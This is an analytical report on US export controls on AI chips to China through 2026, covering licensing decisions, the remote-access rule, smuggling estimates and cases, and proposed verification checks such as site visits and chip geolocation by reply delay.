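The administration tightened the limit on China while it was abandoning the worldwide rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 and other chips with comparable memory or link bandwidth now needed a licence. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was the first time the US government had restricted a chip mainly because of its bandwidth.

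The requirement stopped sales for only a few months. In August BIS approved the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 for China, on condition that the US government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the decision by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and help fund American research. Opponents reply that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so each sale eases a shortage that the controls were meant to create.

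Trade talks complicated the decision. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS held back new controls during tariff negotiations. In July, BIS also lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. Former officials objected that the US government had previously refused to trade national security decisions for commercial concessions. The 15 per cent share also raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences.

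The Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market. Washington had blocked the H20 in the spring of 2025, but by the autumn Beijing was the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China.

### The H200 opening of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the purpose as strengthening national security. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials judge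 each application on its facts, but only for applications that meet these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The United States has enough of the product, so exports will not delay any American customer's order.
- Making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
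- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale does not breach the separate bans on military and other prohibited users and uses.
- The recipient has adequate physical security and screens its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- The exporter lists the remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
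- Before export, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States confirms the chips' specifications there. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch.

The 50 per cent cap is less generous than it looks because it applies to each product separately and American customers are moving to newer chips. The number of H200s that China may buy will stop growing when Americans stop buying them. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

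Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. Chips sent to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States to qualify, and the laboratory can test them there. The US government also charges a 25 per cent duty when they arrive, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. The duty is separate from the BIS rule's conditions and, because it falls on imports, may avoid the constitutional problem that the 15 per cent share raised.

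Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Chinese customers for comments. According to a congressional summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Alibaba and ByteDance provided edits, and a lawyer for Nvidia presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. Nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but this consultation included companies whose access to chips the conditions were supposed to limit.

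BIS could make the change quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the agency's rules from the usual notice and public comment requirements. Bills such as the SAFE Chips Act would make it harder to loosen the limits this way.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence required since October 2022 |
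| A800 and H800 | Same as the A100 and H100 | No licence needed until the tightening of autumn 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | No licence needed until April 2025; BIS approved sales from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| Blackwell data-centre chips | Above 21,000 | Presumption of denial |

### Approved, shipped and received

A licence permits a sale, but the seller still has to ship the chips and the Chinese government has to let them in. In 2026, the numbers of chips licensed, shipped and allowed into China differed greatly.

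The figures for approvals are unusually good because they come from confidential licensing records. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records on 19 November 2026 using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The exact number was 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The chips were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X.

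BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of what companies requested. If each chip counts as one H100, the approved quantity equals about 6 per cent of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* notes that the records stop at 11 May 2026 and that the approvals came from 21 applications. Some applications in the records were for re-exports from other countries or transfers within a country, so the total does not measure how many chips were shipped from the United States.

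Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, and together they received approval for 31 per cent of the total. According to Outlook India, Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this “astonishing” and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Libnanews adds that the Pentagon published the list in June, after the approvals, and that appearing in both documents does not prove that any delivery was illegal. The overlap is still awkward for the policy, which was originally justified on the grounds that civilian sales could help the Chinese military.

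H200 shipments to China started late. In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received a delivery (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees export controls, said "very few" had been shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

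Much of the delay came from Beijing, which limited imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology. In August it began to admit some chips under its own import licences, also granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but it lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. A chip could therefore be licensed by the US and shipped without adding to China's usable compute.

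Sales then grew, and by the autumn "very few" was no longer accurate. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of US$25,000 to US$30,000 each, the total would be roughly 80,000 to 96,000, or about a tenth of the number that BIS had approved by May. The revenue figure does not show how many chips were running in Chinese data centres.

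On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of these sales, had resigned five days earlier over reports about his personal conduct, and BIS had released a new chip rule the day before the announcement. Huang has since returned as chief executive.

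The H200 episode makes it difficult to say how much of China's chip shortage in 2026 US limits caused. For much of the year, BIS had approved far more H200s than the Chinese government would let into the country, so loosening the US rule further would probably have changed little.

### Rented chips and the guidance of May 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries when the chips were “for an entity” headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention data centres that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for chips then rose in the countries around China, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

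In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller cites estimates that rented chips now supply about a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and could supply a third next year. Some American analysts saw an advantage in this, because China might come to depend on computing power that Washington could later cut off. Access to chips abroad is also easier to cut off than access to chips in Shanghai, but a customer can keep any model it has already trained on rented chips.

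By 2026 exporters were unsure whether even direct purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still required a licence. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved it into a different section of the regulations. The doubt arose when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed licences for companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies were.

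BIS presented this as a clarification of existing law, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Under the guidance, legitimate operators of existing data centres could keep using and servicing their chips until BIS told them otherwise.

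### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed chip renting directly in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual detail as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

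The main provision is the 12-million-TPP threshold. Sites that share resources and workloads count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a single cluster over several buildings. Sites that share nothing appear to count separately. Splitting chips among such sites would be little help to a company that wanted to train a large model, though it might be enough for one that wanted to serve many users. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence as this threshold does.

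A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips, but BIS presumes this knowledge if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. The rule covers indirect arrangements, such as a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. It also applies after delivery, so an operator that starts renting chips to Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission even if it bought the chips for something else. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

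The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces export controls. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between preapproved organisations. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

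BIS may lack the authority for some of this. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider sends the customer none of these. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court might therefore treat BIS's well-established power over shipments of new chips differently from its power over the services of a foreign data centre that already has the chips.

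BIS also claims that some renting was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 phrase “for an entity” as already covering data centres in which a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. Companies that thought they had found a legal route may face penalties if BIS is right. Otherwise, the limit on Chinese access was much weaker from 2023 to 2026 than the US government now maintains.

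Within days, Nvidia suspended some sales to data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it waited for the US government to explain how to get licences, Investing News Network reported on 26 November. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that their orders could no longer be shipped, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. Banks also stopped issuing about US$500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. For now the halt goes further than the rule, which requires a licence but does not forbid sales.

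Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may finish under the old terms if they do so by 21 December. Data centres already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

Congress is still investigating how the administration has applied the limits. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia-powered computers into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

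## How restricted chips are diverted and how checks can catch it

All figures for chips smuggled into China are estimates based on known cases. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

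### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and combined the results. For one estimate, it listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 about chips diverted from the legal supply chain. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate from this method was 530,000.

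Epoch AI based its other estimate on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can seek customers openly. It multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It did the same for 2025 with wider ranges, and added a share for chips that never pass through a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000.

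The two medians are close, but the combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which pulled in the extremes, so the combined range starts at 290,000 even though the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Almost 90 per cent of the documented compute comes from two cases, one involving the server maker Super Micro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, so new evidence in either could change the total a lot. The total depends even more on the detection rate, which nobody can measure.

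*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than if the estimates were independent.

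Customs records provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the US$3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the servers in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third country.

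C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual transactions and found far fewer chips. It identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over about six months, and 50 shipments, worth US$13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Those shipments are worth less than 0.5 per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its total is a minimum and the true figure is probably much higher.

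The delay formula gives a rough idea of what the smuggled chips are worth. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories. Another 660,000 multiplies that by 1.55. If methods improve threefold a year, the extra compute is worth

ln 1.55 / ln 3 ≈ 0.40 years,

or about five months. Across Epoch AI's whole range, it is worth between two and nine months. That is a large part of the time the chip limits might gain, but probably not all of it.

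### How the chips get there

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server builders and distributors to many small resellers, so the original exporter may not know who ends up with the hardware. Some buyers are shell companies, and others are real cloud companies outside China that order chips for their own data centres and pass some of them on. Remote access is a separate route, which companies mostly treated as legal until the November 2026 rule.

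The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in South-East Asia bought about US$2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least US$510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Most headlines use the larger figure, which is what the company bought. The indictment alleges that most of those servers went to China, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

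The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea establishes Sun's part in the scheme, but the charges against the other two men remain allegations. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies them, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The sales manager, Steven Chang, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, and says an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme (UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Taiwan had already indicted nine people in August for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. They include a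 senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is thinner. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth US$4.6 billion, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted. The US and Singapore governments are investigating. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that its staff have inspected them, according to UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models*. C4ADS traced the company's ownership to people who may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence that chips were sent there.

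A smaller case has better physical evidence. In November a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The serial numbers show where the rack started and ended up, but they don't identify who moved it.

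Investigators usually uncover chip diversion late. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes authorising chips over 5G mobile networks, notes that in recent prosecutions they worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips were diverted. In one Californian case, the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. Even if the authorities had recovered every chip, some would already have spent more than two years training or running models.

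### Traces of banned chips in published models

In November 2026 a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, published a way to find out which chips a developer had used. It requires no hardware tracking and works on models whose weights anyone can download. Before training, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The number of processor cores on the chip affects which weight receives which number. Training then changes the weights, but traces of the initial values survive. DePue's team tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to find which chips would reproduce those traces.

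Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six Chinese models released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which needs a licence for export to China. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, whose earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. The strongest match for each of the six was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above random variation, compared with about 8 for the best match expected by chance. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

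This is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, and much stronger than the anonymous sources behind earlier press reports. It is weaker evidence of a violation, because the match identifies only the chip that created the initial weights, and a developer could in principle have moved the training to other hardware afterwards. The match also cannot show whether the chip was in Shanghai or in a rented data centre in Malaysia, which Unemployment Labs acknowledges. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but the team ruled them out for one model and thinks them very unlikely for the others. Exports of those AMD chips to China are also restricted.

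The method also reveals little about the scale of smuggling. DePue estimates that each training run needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips, if the developer trained on the same chips that created the initial weights. By Epoch AI's conversion, 3,000 Blackwells equal about 7,500 H100s, or just over 1 per cent of its median estimate of smuggled compute. Developers can also avoid the test by keeping their weights private. The method is most useful to BIS as a lead, because an investigator who knows that DeepSeek used Blackwells can ask where it got them.

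### Papers, visits and cameras

American export controls apply when chips are sold or shipped, and they rely on somebody being able to find out afterwards where the chips went. Ansari argues that the controls provide no way to do this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate each check by how reliably it would catch state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shells, and brokers. They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

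| Check | What a pass shows | Access it requires | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The papers agree with the licence | Records only | Low |
| Site visit | The chips were there that day | The building and its records | High |
| Video inspection | The chips appeared to be there during the call or recording | Cameras or an escorted tour | Medium |
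| Random return request | The requested chips were close by | Temporary removal of chips | High |
| Reply delay | The chip was within a certain distance | A network connection | High |
| Customer screening | Nobody found a link to a barred company | Company records | Medium |
| Comparison of business and declared use | The declared use is plausible | Public records | Low |
| Audit of rented compute | The provider's logs agree with the limit | Usage and billing logs | Medium |

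A document check traces a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. It is cheap, and software can do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald would limit it mainly to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, because following every resale would need the cooperation of many firms and governments. The check catches careless sellers but does little against anyone willing to forge papers, as the Taiwanese defendants allegedly did.

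Site visits give better evidence because an inspector can read the serial numbers on the machines. But they are slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports. The inspector also needs to know which machines should be there. BIS has records of cumulative shipments, but most foreign data centres don't have to keep an inventory for it. Only those in a special approval programme must do so and report twice a year.

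According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, Sun helped to stage dummy servers to deceive a Commerce Department officer in December 2025, when the real ones had already gone to China. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker set out thousands of non-working machines and moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check identities in advance, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key, which a dummy cannot do.

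Even a genuine inspection soon goes out of date. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers installed chips in data centres abroad, waited until they had passed inspection, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Given these cases, a "high" rating for site visits seems generous unless inspectors make repeated, unannounced visits. Inspectors also see only the sites they know about. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

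An auditor can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling there, either through fixed cameras, as the IAEA does with some nuclear material, or by directing an employee who carries a camera through the building. Either way, the company controls what is in front of the camera, and software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted streams that the auditor controls, cameras that film one another, and unexpected requests, such as to open a particular rack. These measures make deception harder but do not help if the racks themselves are fake, so an auditor would still want electronic proof of the chips' identity.

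### Asking for the chips back

A more unusual proposal would make owners hand over chips picked at random. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time.

The number of requests needed depends on how many chips are missing. If a share f of an owner's chips has gone and BIS asks for n at random, the chance that at least one missing chip is among them is

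1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, ten random requests would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. Random returns are therefore likely to catch the large diversions that make up most of the documented total, but they could easily miss an owner who sells a few chips.

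The burden on owners looks tolerable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, so data centres already know how to swap them. Newer systems that join 72 chips in one rack may be harder to take apart. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a chip with a false serial number, and BIS would need to create a register of owners. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

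### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also show roughly where it is without anybody touching it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs its reply with its built-in key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

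A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment delays the signal.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, since even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia are also close enough to reply in that time. The test is much harder to use near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could make an honest owner fail.

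The test can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because owners can deliberately delay a reply and a bad connection can also slow it down. A slow or missing reply should therefore lead to a video call or a visit before any penalty. Replies are harder to speed up. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private links to make a chip seem closer than it is. In ordinary fibre, such a link removes detours but cannot beat the limit. A radio link comes close to 300 km per millisecond, which widens the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km, but Hainan is still outside it. The more serious danger is that somebody takes over a landmark or copies the key out of a chip.

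Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than US$1 million for the software and between US$2.5 million and US$12.5 million a year for the landmarks. By comparison, one smuggler told reporters of a single order worth US$120 million. Developers have built a basic version of the software for the H100. Nvidia is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, and has offered it as an option. The software will do little to stop smugglers unless BIS makes it a condition of export, so that an owner who switches it off has to explain why.

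Chips cannot reply while they are boxed, so the method does not work during shipping and storage, when much diversion happens. It would also miss many chips that are already abroad. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that owners cannot add the feature to hardware without suitable built-in software, so this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. A developer could also combine old, untracked chips with new ones in the same training run.

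### Checking the buyer and the rented compute

Exporters already collect information about their customers, mostly company names, addresses and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to identify the real owners, directors and data-centre addresses as well, and to compare these with American sanctions and export lists. Commercial software can do much of this. These checks happen before the sale, when a diversion is easiest to stop, but they cannot show what a customer does later. They also depend on the records, so a new company with a clean history and a nominee owner may pass.

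An outside auditor could check whether the exporter did this work properly. But exporters decide which customers to report, and an exporter who would rather not know has a reason to report fewer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS automatically compare the reports with licences and shipping records, which would reveal large buyers that no exporter had reported.

Checking what the chips will be used for is even harder. An auditor can ask whether an order fits the customer's business, and should question a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips. But a front company can explain a large order by claiming to be a cloud provider, since cloud providers buy chips in bulk.

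For rented chips, the auditor has to rely on the provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald would calculate each customer's use as

operations = peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips.

A customer that runs 750 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed uses about 4.6 × 10^24 operations. If it splits the work evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of the total, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The remote-access rule, issued after Avellar and Grunewald wrote, limits the capacity available to Chinese customers at one data centre rather than the total they use over time. An auditor checking compliance would have to look at how many chips the provider had allocated at once.

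Cloud companies already keep most of these records for billing. Software can also pick out AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time, but only where the provider cooperated and nobody tried to disguise the work. A provider that wants to hide a Chinese customer can falsify its logs, and comparing them with the site's electricity use would catch only crude attempts.

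Avellar and Grunewald recommend layers of checks, with reply delay as the routine test, video when something looks wrong, and visits for the worst cases. Three independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven out of eight, but real checks are less independent. In the Super Micro case, the same small group allegedly falsified the records, staged the servers and misled the inspector. Combining methods helps most when they depend on different people, for instance when a measurement from a landmark run by Nvidia contradicts a reseller's document.

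### Who enforces the rules

BIS has little money for this work. Its entire budget in 2025 was US$191 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made US$140 million from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was US$55 million. The White House asked Congress to give BIS US$313 million for 2026 and US$450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even US$450 million would not be enough, so they prefer methods that need few extra officials.

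They would have BIS accredit private auditors, who could visit sites and review customer checks. No such system exists yet, although BIS already relies on independent laboratories to confirm the specifications of H200s bound for China. Private auditors could cover far more sites than BIS can, but an auditor chosen and paid by the exporter has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their checks.

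Liability also weakens along the supply chain. Nvidia or a server builder is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it had “knowledge” that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Warning signs oblige a seller to ask questions, but a seller that received plausible answers and kept the paperwork is usually safe. Gigabyte's account of the Shanghai rack follows this pattern. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law. BIS can fine them without going to court, but arresting them requires an indictment and usually another government's help.

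Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and CNAS calculated that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to fines of more than US$200 million. Whether these penalties deter smugglers depends on the odds of being caught. Epoch AI lists one order of servers that was worth about US$50 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for US$103 million in China, a gross profit of about US$53 million. If a quarter of such deals are detected, the fine has to exceed four times the profit, or US$212 million, before smuggling loses money on average. The largest fines are therefore only just big enough, assuming BIS can collect them. Detecting more deals would help as much as raising fines. To increase detection, CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the American securities regulator does.

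Much of the enforcement has to happen in countries that did not make the rules. Malaysia introduced its own permits for American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026, its customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth US$12.2 million that exporters had declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Customs officials linked the shipment to a group behind five attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers. But the Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government admits it lacks specific laws to stop the physical re-export of chips. The seizures suggest that the permit rule has some effect, but it may not be enough to support a prosecution. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

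### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then put it into its version of the annual defence bill. By November the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still have to pass the package, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

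The committee's version gives the department a year to require a method that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department can choose among methods such as timed replies and periodic audits, so it could comply with the act without requiring any form of location tracking. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might know when to expect one. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point.

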